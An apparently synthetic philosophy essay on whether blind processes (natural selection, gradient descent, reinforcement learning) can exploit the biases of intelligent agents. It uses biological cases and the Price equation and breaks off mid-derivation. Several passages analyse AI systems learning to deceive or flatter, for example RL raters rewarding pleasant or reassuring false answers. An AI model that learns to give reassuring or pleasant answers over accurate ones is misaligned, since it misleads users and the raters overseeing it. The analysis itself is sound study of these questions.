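# Whether non-intelligent processes can exploit the biases of intelligent agents

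## The question and the terms it uses

Natural selection has no beliefs, plans or understanding, yet many of the organisms it has produced live off the mistakes of animals that can perceive, learn and sometimes reason. Biologists describe such cases with verbs like "exploit", "deceive" and "manipulate", which in ordinary speech apply to people who know what they are doing. Philosophers of biology have long asked whether those verbs are literally true of a virus or a moth. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because engineers build AI systems with procedures that, like selection, improve a product through many small changes without understanding it.

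A recent dispute illustrates the question. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warned that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They hold that an organism doesn't need superior intelligence to harm or manipulate another. Their example in the paper's press release, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is the rabies virus, which exploits its mammalian hosts. They conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

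In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a commentary for PNAS, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that people who talk of products manipulating us often attribute the purpose to the wrong party. People bred poodles for fluffiness, so he thinks it would be redundant and misleading to say that poodle genes "manipulate" the human liking for cute things. If a company or a criminal selects software for its hold on users, the purpose belongs to the company or the criminal.

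The two sides disagree about less than this suggests. Boudry grants that blind evolution can produce deception with no intention behind it, so they agree about the rabies virus. They disagree about cases like one he quotes from the PNAS paper, where Müller and his co-authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose and cannabis for more THC. Müller and his co-authors see plants that prospered through a human weakness, while Boudry sees growers getting what they wanted. The facts of plant breeding will not settle this, because the two sides have different ideas of what counts as exploiting someone.

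Exploiting a bias is also narrower than doing harm. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier work on the ethics of evolving machines, warns that robots with no more than animal intelligence could do significant harm because of their bodies and their capacity to cooperate in numbers. They could do so without anyone misjudging anything. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the PNAS paper, mentions cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. That harm did not depend on any mistake by those organisms either. A blind process can plainly produce things that destroy more intelligent ones, but it is less obvious that it can produce things that work through the errors of more intelligent ones, or that we should call this exploitation when it does.

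### Natural selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of Darwin's theory. It has three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
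- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations, so that success runs in families.

In 1985 Lewontin reworded the heredity condition to require that offspring resemble their parents in the traits themselves, and he called the three conditions together necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter that quotes this wording, treats it as a conditional: if all three conditions hold, a trait may be expected to evolve.

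A variant can spread under simple conditions. Suppose 1 per cent of a population carries the variant, carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest, and offspring always take after their parents. The ratio of carriers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so carriers are the majority after 49 generations. If offspring did not resemble their parents, the advantage would not accumulate across generations.

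Selection does not depend on DNA. Boudry and Friederich describe it as substrate-neutral in *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophical paper that Müller and his co-authors were partly answering. They note that Darwin extended it to languages and cultural artefacts. A rumour or a computer program can therefore be a product of selection if it varies, spreads unequally and passes its features on.

"Natural selection" is also used narrowly to mean only the sorting of variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls the wider use, which covers the whole repeated cycle, the "capacious" one and attributes it to Lewontin. The wider use is the one that matters for exploitation, because the cycle can build new features, while sorting alone only removes variants.

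Lewontin's three conditions neither require a goal nor rule one out. Breeding dogs by picking the gentlest puppies of each litter satisfies all three, so blindness needs its own definition. A blind process generates variants and keeps some of them without representing a goal or predicting results. Natural selection in the wild is the standard case. It is blind in generating variants, because mutations arise at random, and in sorting them, because the sorting depends on what variants actually do rather than what anyone expects. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that AI systems need not be limited to random variation, since a language model might work out what code it needed and find it.

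An evolutionary process can be more or less blind. Boudry and Friederich borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which populations can be more or less typical cases of evolution along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are copied and how much passes between lineages. They consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension for AI. An engineer who has some idea of what a change will do can skip many trials that a mutating bacterium would need.

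Some biologists would also qualify the claim that nature is blind. *Evolutionary Connectionism* raises the possibility that evolution shapes how organisms develop so that useful variants turn up more readily in environments the lineage has never met, though it puts "predict" and "anticipate" in quotation marks. Past selection would then have left behind a store of variants that tend to be useful. This would make evolution better at generating variants without giving it foresight, because it still would not compare future outcomes and choose one.

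### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent is the usual way of adjusting them. Engineers first choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs lie from the outputs they want. The training program then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and it moves all the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols:

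θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L (the gradient) for the list of slopes, and η for the step size. For example, a toy network might have one parameter w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, which moves w to 1.08, and further steps bring it as close to 3 as one likes. Anyone can read the best value off this formula, but nobody can do that for a network with billions of parameters, and the program adjusts them using only the local slopes.

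This makes gradient descent less blind than mutation in one respect, because a calculation picks the direction of each step, whereas mutations occur without regard to their effects. One could even call the slope a prediction, though only of how a tiny change would affect a single score. The procedure contains no representation of what the score is *for*, or of what the finished network will do once people use it. It also doesn't keep a population of rivals. It fits the definition of a blind process loosely, as a single line of variants in which each replaces the one before.

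Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can write down the right output but a person or a program can score the result. The system tries an action and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions in each situation) so that actions which earned a high reward become more probable. One simple version, after action a in situation s has earned reward R, is:

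θ_new = θ_old + η R ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in parameter space that makes the policy π more likely to choose a again, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Suppose a program starts out choosing evenly between two kinds of answer, and a rater gives 1 to the pleasant kind and 0 to the accurate kind. Each pleasant answer makes the next pleasant answer more likely, while accurate answers change nothing. Eventually the program almost always gives pleasant answers, although no part of the procedure contains information about why the rater liked them.

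Reinforcement learning is closer to trial and selection than ordinary gradient descent is, because the system has to act before the procedure has any feedback to use. But there is still only one learner, with no births or deaths. In some versions, the system learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to compare actions before trying them. To that extent, it has foresight and is not blind.

### Bias and intelligence

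A bias is a systematic tendency to judge or choose wrongly in a particular direction, measured against the facts or the agent's own aims. Plain error is not systematic. If someone always overestimates the number of coins in a jar, a swindler can count on the next guess being too high, which he could not do if the guesses scattered evenly above and below the true number.

The two yardsticks can give different results. Suppose a missed fire is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. A smoke detector then serves its owner best if it sounds whenever the chance of a fire is above about one in a thousand, so a great many of its alarms will be false. The detector is heavily biased towards fire when measured against the facts, but it has no bias worth correcting when measured against what its owner wants. The same may be true of an animal that bolts at every rustle, so anyone who says that a rival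 exploits the animal's "bias" needs to say which yardstick they mean.

A bias is also relative to an environment. *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper on why people treat chatbots as if they had minds, gives an example. While human thinking evolved, everything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living body with needs and a continuing life, so inferring a mind from fluent talk was a sound rule. Chatbots talk fluently without having such a body, and people still infer a mind, even when they know better. *The Embodied Hijack* objects to calling this a simple error, since the brain is applying expectations that fitted every earlier setting. That is the right account of where the response comes from, but a rule that is well founded in one environment can become a bias in the next without any change in the person. If half of a person's fluent correspondents were machines with no minds, the old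 rule would be wrong about half of them, always in the same direction.

Intelligence is harder to define, and the choice of definition can settle the question by accident. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* defines it broadly as the ability to cope with a complex and changing world, and finds its basic form in animals, plants and microbes. This definition is reasonable for a biologist interested in what living things share, but it counts almost any parasite as intelligent, which leaves hardly any non-intelligent exploiters to ask about. The narrower definition keeps the contrast by treating intelligence as the capacity to model how things work and use the model to pursue one's aims, above all by foresight, which means choosing among options by their predicted results before trying them. By this definition, people have a great deal of intelligence, many other animals have some, and viruses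 have none.

Intelligence in this sense does not give an agent any particular aim. Boudry's example is the chess program, which now far outplays every grandmaster but has become no harder to control. Intelligence also does not protect an agent from bias. An agent must make judgements or choices to get them wrong, so in one way intelligence creates more to exploit.

### Process and product

Either the rabies virus or the selection that shaped it could be called the exploiter. Selection acted across a vast number of infections and gains nothing from any of them, whereas the virus in a particular dog (or its lineage) gains when the dog's behaviour helps it spread. Leslie Orgel's quip that evolution is cleverer than you are, which Boudry and Friederich use as an epigraph, is about the process of selection, while Müller and his co-authors' remark about rabies is about a product of it. Evidence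 for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the other.

There may be more than two candidates. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes a moth that has deceptive wing markings but no idea what it is doing, and he says the deception serves the interest of the moth's genes. With AI, the candidates include the training procedure, the trained model and the people who chose the score. *Self-Concern Across Scales* draws attention to the people, noting that designers pick the fitness criteria in evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that breed other programs.

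A process and its product can also differ in intelligence. Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced the human brain. Reinforcement learning can produce a chess program that searches many moves ahead. Conversely, a thoughtful person can design a mousetrap. Showing that a process has no foresight therefore leaves open whether its product has any.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that an AI system's deception gives it leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came out of training. That seems right about the immediate damage to the victim, but the deception's origin matters more for predicting what the system will do next. A feature that selection kept because it fooled people is likely to keep fooling them in similar conditions, while one that merely resembles deception may not.

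The first question to settle is whether exploiting a bias requires knowing about it, or whether gaining from it is enough. If knowledge is unnecessary, something else must explain how a feature comes to fit a bias that nothing has noticed. That explanation will bear on whether the exploiter is the process, the product, the genes or a person in the background. Outsmarting an opponent may require more than exploiting a bias does, because someone can lose to a rival that never modelled their moves. Comparisons between evolution and advanced AI depend on all of these answers, and on how much of the work of building AI is blind.

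## What counts as exploiting a bias

Gaining from someone's bias does not require knowing about it. An orchid can do it, and so can a young cuckoo. But gaining is not quite enough, because all sorts of things benefit from a mistake by luck. In the functional sense, exploiting a bias involves five conditions:

- **Bias.** The victim has a systematic tendency to misjudge or mischoose.
- **Use.** Some feature of the exploiter has its effect through that tendency.
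- **Gain.** The exploiter, or its lineage, does better as a result.
- **Loss.** The victim does worse than it would have done by judging correctly.
- **History.** The feature exists, or has persisted, because it works in this way.

The history condition is the most useful one for distinguishing exploitation from luck. The loss condition is the most open to dispute, and some biologists use the word "exploitation" without requiring a loss.

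### Beetles on bottles

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles at Dongara in Western Australia (Australian Geographic, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the females, which are large and cannot fly. Gwynne and Rentz laid four bottles side by side on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and a total of six males mounted them. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to the way its small bumps reflect light, which resembles the reflection from the pits on a beetle's body. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner*.

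The males stayed on the bottles until the researchers removed them. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) describes a male that held on while ants bit his genitals. The beetles had a bias, the bottles affected them through it, and they lost time and sometimes their lives. But a bottle gains nothing from a beetle, and no brewer chose the bumps with beetles in mind. The bottles therefore fail the gain and history conditions, without which we would have to say that litter exploits insects.

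The ants are a harder case because they did gain from the males' error. Rentz told Live Science (*Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*) that ants were dragging beetles off the bottles, and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles. But as far as anyone knows, the ants were foraging as they would anywhere. If a colony came to patrol bottles since it reliably found distracted beetles there, the habit would persist because of the bias, and the ants would be exploiting it. This would be true whether the habit was learned or produced by natural selection.

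The victim's species need not suffer a large loss. Mitchell (2016) notes that the bottles were not thought to endanger the beetles' survival as a species. Individual males still did worse than they would have by ignoring the bottles.

### Orchids that imitate females

A male wasp on a sexually deceptive orchid makes much the same mistake as a beetle on a bottle, but the orchid benefits because the wasp moves its pollen without getting any nectar. At least 22 genera of orchids attract males in this way, according to *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*. The flower typically gives off a nearly perfect copy of the female insect's sex pheromone, and its lip (a modified petal called the labellum) partly imitates her look and texture. When a male tries to copulate with the lip, he touches the flower's pollen mass and its stigma, the part that receives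 pollen, according to *Mate-Searching Behaviour of Common and Rare Wasps*.

The scent is good evidence for the history condition. Insect mating signals differ between species, and each of these orchids attracts almost exclusively the males of one species or a few close relatives. A match that close to one insect's pheromone would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had not kept the scent for its effect on males. The loss is less certain. A male spends time and effort on the flower that he could have spent finding a female, but the size of the loss must depend on how scarce females are and how quickly he learns to avoid the flowers.

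The victim's mistake and the exploiter's gain can also happen at different times. In the Australian orchid *Caladenia robinsonii*, the sepal tips release the scent that attracts male wasps. *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* reports that 57 per cent of the wasps that landed tried to copulate with those tips, while 27 per cent tried to feed at the base of the labellum. Only feeding was associated with pollen transfer. The flower gains when some of the wasps it attracts through a sexual error then try to feed. It still meets the use condition, because the wasps would not have come without the false scent.

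### The cuckoo's begging call

A newly hatched common cuckoo throws the host's eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the foster parents then feed it as much as they would feed a whole brood. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, tested whether its size explains this by giving reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick to raise. These large chicks did not get enough food. Times Higher Education's *Cuckoos' con starts in the nest* (1998) describes the next step, in which a lone blackbird chick got one chick's share, but got enough for a brood when the researchers added a recording of a cuckoo's call. At ordinary nests, playing the call of a cuckoo or a whole brood increased feeding, but playing the call of a single reed warbler chick did not.

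Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, explained why the call works. Reed warbler parents decide how much food to bring by combining the sight of the chicks' open mouths with the sound of their calls. Together, the two signals indicate the brood's needs more accurately than either does alone. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, so its visual signal is weak, and its unusually rapid calling compensates.

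These experiments identify the feature that hosts respond to, which observing a parasitised nest could not. *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (Noble, Davies and colleagues, 1999) reports that robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave their own chicks with artificially reddened mouths no more food than the others. This is evidence against the long-held view that the cuckoo's bright red mouth is a supernormal stimulus, meaning an exaggerated version of a natural trigger that gets a stronger response than the real thing. The red mouth therefore fails the use condition for these hosts, even though it looks like a way of exploiting them.

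Only some of the parents' losses come from exploiting a bias. They lose their own brood because the cuckoo chick pushes it out of the nest, which doesn't depend on any error by the parents. The begging call then gets them to spend food and effort on a chick that is not theirs, for 17 to 20 days compared with 11 to 14 for their own young.

The parents' feeding rule works well in any nest without a cuckoo, but it can still count as an exploitable bias, because exploitation requires only a predictable mistake. The same is true earlier, when hosts accept a cuckoo's egg. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) considers two explanations for why they do. Either the hosts' defences have not yet caught up with the cuckoo, or hosts and cuckoos have reached a balance in which rejecting eggs does the hosts as much harm as good. If the second is right, accepting eggs may be the host's best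 available policy, even though it leads to a predictable mistake in nests with a cuckoo.

A bias found in one species may be absent in another. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* mentions that cuckoo calls also increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, an American species that did not evolve alongside the common cuckoo. But the study itself found that parasites' begging calls reduced care in an uncommon host.

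### Túngara frogs and the question of loss

Male túngara frogs in Panama call to females with a "whine" that lasts about 400 milliseconds and falls from roughly 900 to 400 hertz. They often add one or more "chucks", each lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds at around 2,300 hertz, according to *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal*. Females prefer calls with chucks.

Michael Ryan and colleagues argued in 1990 that this preference is older than the chuck, and that males evolved a sound that fitted the hearing females already had. They compared the hearing of túngara females with that of a related species whose males do not chuck, and found similar tuning in the part of the inner ear that responds to chucks. Ryan and Rand also added chucks to the whines of another species in the same group. *Development of Communication Behaviour* reports that females of that species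 preferred the altered calls, even though these calls were new to them. The preference is also not very specific, since an artificial chuck containing only lower frequencies works too, as *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* notes.

The comparison with relatives is indirect, because nobody can test the frogs' extinct ancestors. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* describes this kind of comparison as the only available method. If related species share a preference whether or not their males have the matching signal, the preference probably came before the signal.

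Biologists call this "sensory exploitation", and most of the five conditions hold. The male gains a mate, the chuck works through a tendency in the female, and it plausibly spread for that reason. But the female may lose nothing, because all túngara males can produce chucks, so by following one she still finds a mate of her own species. A preference that does her no harm is hardly a mistake, so it does not count as a bias measured against her own aims. If chucks turned out to lead females to worse mates or into danger, the preference would count as a bias.

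It seems better to keep the loss condition and treat the biologists' "sensory exploitation" as a technical term for signals that evolved to fit an existing sensitivity. Dropping the condition would match their usage, but then a flower that honestly advertises nectar in colours that bees happen to see well would count as exploiting the bees.

A victim's loss should be measured against what it would have gained by judging correctly, because an exploiter can leave its victim better off than no encounter would have. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) describes a simple game that illustrates this. A female bird chooses how much effort, x, to put into breeding. When a male is present, his payoff is x and hers is x − x². Her best choice is x = 0.5, which gives him 0.5 and her 0.25. If some feature of the male induces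 her to put in 0.7 instead, he gets 0.7 and she gets 0.21. She has lost 0.04 compared with her best choice, but she is still better off than if she had never met him, when her payoff would be zero.

Enquist and his colleagues also list conflict of interest as one of three conditions necessary for manipulation to evolve. If an effort of 0.5 had been best for both birds, the male would have gained nothing by pushing the female past it.

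The same test helps with the dispute over sugar beet. The growers wanted sucrose and got it, so they lost nothing by their own aims. Someone who eats more sugar than they would choose on reflection has lost something, and the beet's lineage has gained from it. The plant may therefore exploit some people while serving others. But the history condition holds only to the extent that this overeating, rather than ordinary demand for sugar, explains why the beet became sweeter.

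### Whether the rabies virus exploits a bias

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the rabies virus as an example of a simple manipulator. The virus infects the brain and gets into the saliva, and an infected dog may become aggressive and bite, which passes the virus on. The virus benefits, the dog dies, and selection presumably favoured whatever viral features cause the biting. But it is doubtful whether the virus exploits a bias in the dog.

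One test of whether a process exploits a bias is whether an agent with better judgement would have escaped it. A reed warbler that could tell one fast-calling chick from four chicks would not overfeed a cuckoo, and a wasp with a finer sense of smell might leave the orchid alone. But a dog with perfect judgement about rivals and danger would still be at risk of biting once rabies had reached its brain, because the virus damages the brain instead of giving it misleading evidence.

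Philosophers have noticed a similar gap in theories of deception. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, discuss James Mahon's suggestion that a deceiver has to produce the false belief in a normal way, so inserting something into a person's brain would not count. They mention parasites of the genus *Microphallus*, which make small crustaceans swim at the surface instead of the bottom, so predators are more likely to eat them. The crustacean need not misread its surroundings for this to happen.

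Rabies exploits dogs in the broad sense of living at their expense, and it changes their behaviour to its own benefit, but it bypasses their judgement. It may use a dog's tendency to bite when threatened, but biting real threats is not a bias. If the infection made harmless things seem threatening, the dog would be misjudging them, but the virus would have created that error. Rabies therefore supports the claim that a mindless thing can harm and even steer a more intelligent one. The cuckoo and the orchid are better evidence that a mindless thing can exploit a more intelligent one's errors.

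### The money pump

A bias makes an agent exploitable, but having the bias doesn't mean the agent has been exploited. The money pump, a standard argument in decision theory, illustrates this. Suppose Anna prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay £1 to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She starts with cherries. A trader offers her bananas for the cherries and £1, then apples for the bananas and £1, then cherries for the apples and £1, and she accepts each time. She now has cherries again and £3 less. If she started with £300 and her preferences never change, the trader can run the cycle a hundred times in total.

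Decision theorists usually use the argument to show that cyclic preferences are flawed. But Anna had those preferences before the trader arrived, and if she had lived somewhere with only one kind of fruit, nobody would have drained her savings. She might also protect herself without changing her preferences, by seeing where the trades were going and refusing the first one.

The trader doesn't have to understand Anna either. A shop's software could vary its offers at random, repeat the ones that bring in money, and settle on the cycle of three trades without containing any description of her preferences. The shop would not yet meet the history condition on the first lucky sale, but it would meet all five conditions once those offers persisted because they worked on people like her.

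Exploiting a bias does not always involve deception. Every offer the trader makes is accurate, and Anna knows exactly what she is buying.

### Knowing use and unfair advantage

If the trader works out Anna's preferences and designs the trades around them, he exploits her in the intentional sense as well. To exploit someone in that sense, the exploiter must be an agent who represents the victim's bias and uses it for a purpose. In the functional sense, only the victim has to be an agent, because the victim must be able to judge or choose.

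In the moral sense, exploiting a person means taking unfair advantage of them, as Alan Wertheimer analyses it in *Exploitation* (1996). Only an agent that can be held to standards of fairness can do this, so an orchid cannot, however much the insects that visit it lose. This sense also does not require a bias. A driver stranded in a snowstorm may correctly judge that it is worth paying £1,000 for a tow that normally costs £100. She is better off for having paid, but the tow-truck owner may still have treated her unfairly. Wertheimer discusses such mutually beneficial deals at length.

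Intentional exploitation can also be fair. A chess player who knows that her opponent is greedy may offer a pawn as bait. She is knowingly using his bias to win, but this is fair because setting traps is part of the game.

Much of the discomfort with saying that viruses or flowers exploit animals probably comes from hearing "exploit" in its moral sense when the speaker means the functional one. The functional claim implies a history, but not blame or a plan. A speaker who has no evidence of that history should say only that the thing benefits from the mistake.

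### Deception without intentions

Philosophers have worked out functional accounts of deception in more detail than functional accounts of exploitation. A common example of functional deception is the firefly genus *Photuris*, whose females copy the flashes of *Photinus* females, attract *Photinus* males and eat them, presumably without planning to deceive them.

Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), starts from how much a signal changes probabilities. The information that a message m carries about a state of the world q is:

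I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

Here P(q) is the probability of the state before the message, and P(q | m) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a male at some spot has a 20 per cent chance of finding a mate, a 5 per cent chance of finding a predatory *Photuris*, and a 75 per cent chance of finding neither. Both kinds of female always give the same flash. After a flash, the chance of a mate is 80 per cent and of a predator 20 per cent. Each probability has quadrupled, so the flash carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits about each.

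For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. When the flash comes from a *Photuris*, it raises the probability of a mate who is not there, so it misinforms. As Artiga and Paternotte set out his account, deception also requires that such signals systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Let a be what the receiver does because of the signal, and a* what would be best for the receiver in the true state q. Then:

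π_S(q, a) > π_S(q, a*) and π_R(q, a) < π_R(q, a*)

where π_S and π_R are the payoffs to sender and receiver. For the male firefly, a is approaching and a* is staying away. By approaching he provides the predator with a meal and loses his life.

These inequalities closely match the gain and loss conditions for exploitation. Manolo Martínez objected in 2019 that they are too broad. He treats sender and receiver as jointly managing a limited communication channel, and he argues that some fully cooperative ways of managing it count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* discusses his argument.

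Artiga and Paternotte worry, conversely, that requiring gain and loss excludes too much. Some lies help the listener, sometimes at the liar's own expense, but they are still lies. So they define deception by history alone. A state is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it, where a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it explains why hearts exist, while the thumping noise is only a side effect.

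The definition distinguishes deception from honest mistakes. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when no predator is near, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. A capuchin may also give a false alarm because it has mistaken something for a predator. Both calls misinform the group, but only the first has the function of misinforming, so only the first is deception. Artiga and Paternotte admit that they found no case in nature of deception that helps its target or harms the deceiver. They rely on imagined cases, such as an animal that spots a dangerous predator and saves its relatives by giving the alarm call for a different predator.

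Their account then met an objection about half-truths. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad. Seeing a monarch raises the probability that the butterfly is a viceroy, so in Skyrms's terms a monarch's wings misinform, even though a bird that avoids both makes no mistake. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, responded by narrowing the definition. A deceptive trait must now have the function of causing a false representation, and must do so by partly copying something else. This definition includes a stick insect that a bird mistakes for a twig, but excludes the monarch, which only keeps the bird from knowing which butterfly it has seen.

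The revised definition is convincing for deception but would not work for exploitation. A bird with plenty of other insects to eat loses almost nothing by missing a stick insect, so it is deceived but not seriously exploited. Anna's honest trader exploits her without deceiving her. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić reports a related change of mind, having dropped, partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments, a plan to treat deception as a kind of manipulation.

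### Boudry's demand for a stake

Boudry requires a deceiver to have a stake in the deception, not just a history. His July 2026 essay, *What Does AI Want?*, describes deception in biology as the strategic transmission of false information to benefit one's own survival or reproduction. This doesn't require consciousness. In his example of a moth with deceptive wings, the moth's genes have "interests" because how common they become depends on whether the wings fool predators. A deployed language model has no such stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. On his view, it produces only the appearance of deception, much as a chatbot that declares its love produces only the appearance of romance.

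He supports this with a remark by the AI researcher Eric Drexler that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

Boudry is right that it matters whether a deceiver has a stake, in the sense that its success still affects what gets copied. When it has one, selection will probably favour a better trick once victims learn to resist the current one. But a stake in the future is a strange requirement for deceiving someone now. If a moth becomes sterile, its propagation no longer depends on fooling the next bird, yet its wings fool the bird exactly as before, and for the same evolutionary reason.

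Boudry could answer that the stake belongs to the genes, which other moths also carry. That is a good answer, but it moves the stake from the individual to something that persists across individuals. Something similar may persist in the making of an AI system. If a rater in reinforcement learning rewards a false answer because it is reassuring, the parameter settings that produced it are more likely to survive the next adjustment. Whether the tendency to give such answers persists therefore depends on whether the rater falls for them. Drexler's remark fits this case quite well, because he identifies parameters as one of the things selection acts on.

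The parallel has limits. Training usually involves no breeding population, and Boudry requires a cohesive agent whose survival is at stake. A tendency to reassure people is not such an agent. The loop also stops when developers fix the parameters and release the model, though it can restart if they use people's reactions to train the next version. So something comparable to a stake may exist during training and between versions, even when a particular deployed copy has none.

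The reply also depends on how the behaviour arose. Boudry says that training data gives rise to the mere appearance of deception. A model may well produce misleading sentences because it learned from text in which people mislead each other. In that case no one rewarded it for misleading anyone, and Boudry's argument is the stronger one. But if raters rewarded the misleading answers because the answers misled them, the history condition holds, and "mere appearance" seems the wrong description. Finding out which happened would require examining how the particular model came to behave as it does.

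### Whether every adaptation exploits something

If exploitation depends so heavily on history and gain, every adaptation might count as an exploiter. All adaptations exist because they benefited their bearers, and many did so at another's expense.

Most adaptations fail the bias condition. Thick fur works by keeping an animal warm, which doesn't depend on another animal's judgement. A wolf that outruns a deer harms it, but the deer may have judged everything correctly. Even adaptations that depend on another animal's judgement often depend on that judgement being correct, as when bright skin warns predators off a poisonous frog.

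Camouflage is harder to classify. Artiga and Paternotte count it as deceptive when it causes or maintains a false representation, such as "there is no prey here", but not when the predator merely fails to notice anything. A similar distinction applies to bias. A bird that cannot make out a moth at fifty metres has limited eyesight, while one that regularly mistakes moths for bark at close range is making a systematic error. The five conditions will not decide every case in between.

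Even so, the functional sense covers many exploiters. According to *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*, an estimated third of all orchids, between 6,500 and 8,000 species, attract pollinators by deception, most of them by imitating flowers that offer food. These orchids are good candidates because their visitors get nothing in return. A flower that rewards its visitors with nectar is also a product of selection, but it doesn't exploit a bias by doing so.

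## How selection finds a bias without knowing of it

An orchid can come to match the pheromone of one wasp species without anything in its history representing the fact that male wasps are easy to fool. The match builds up through a cycle in which the wasp acts as a judge, meaning an agent whose responses affect which variants persist:

1. Variants appear, and they differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge.
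2. The judge responds more strongly to some variants than to others, partly because of its bias.
3. The variants it favours survive or leave more copies.
4. New variation arises among the copies, and the cycle repeats in a population that already suits the bias slightly better.

The bias is in the judge, and none of the four steps requires a description of it. A biologist could work out what male wasps respond to by studying the flowers, but the cycle doesn't depend on anyone doing so.

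### The Price equation

The Price equation gives the amount by which one round of this cycle changes a feature. George Price derived it in London while reworking W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the feature an item has, z̄ is the average of z across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. The number of copies an item leaves is w, and w̄ is the average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two, which is positive when items with more of the feature tend to leave more copies. Δz is the average difference between an item's copies and the item itself, and E stands for the average over all the items. If copying introduces no overall drift in the feature, the last term is zero, which leaves the covariance form:

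Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Suppose four headlines have exaggeration levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and readers' sharing habits give them 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies, respectively. The copies have levels of 1, 2, 3 and 3, so average exaggeration rises from 1.5 to 2.25. The equation gives the same rise of 0.75, because the covariance between exaggeration and number of copies is 0.75 and the average number of copies is 1.

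The equation holds whatever causes the covariance. Exaggerated headlines might spread because exaggeration works on readers, or because they happened to appear on a popular website. Only the first case would meet the history condition for exploitation.

### A judge with a bias

Suppose a judge gives each item a score s = v + b, where v is the item's true value to the judge and b is its appeal to the judge's bias. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, v has a standard deviation of 1 and b of 2, and the correlation between v and b is −0.6. A negative correlation is plausible wherever the two compete for resources, as when a writer can spend an hour either checking the facts or improving the headline.

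These numbers fix everything else:

- Cov(v, b) = −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2
- Var(s) = 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the standard deviation of s is σ_s ≈ 1.612
- Cov(v, s) = Var(v) + Cov(v, b) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2
- Cov(b, s) = Var(b) + Cov(v, b) = 4 − 1.2 = 2.8

Now suppose that only the top 1 per cent of items by score leave copies. In a normal distribution, the top 1 per cent lie on average 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, and breeders call this number the selection intensity, i. For normally distributed features, the covariance form of the Price equation then becomes:

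Δv̄ = i × Cov(v, s) / σ_s

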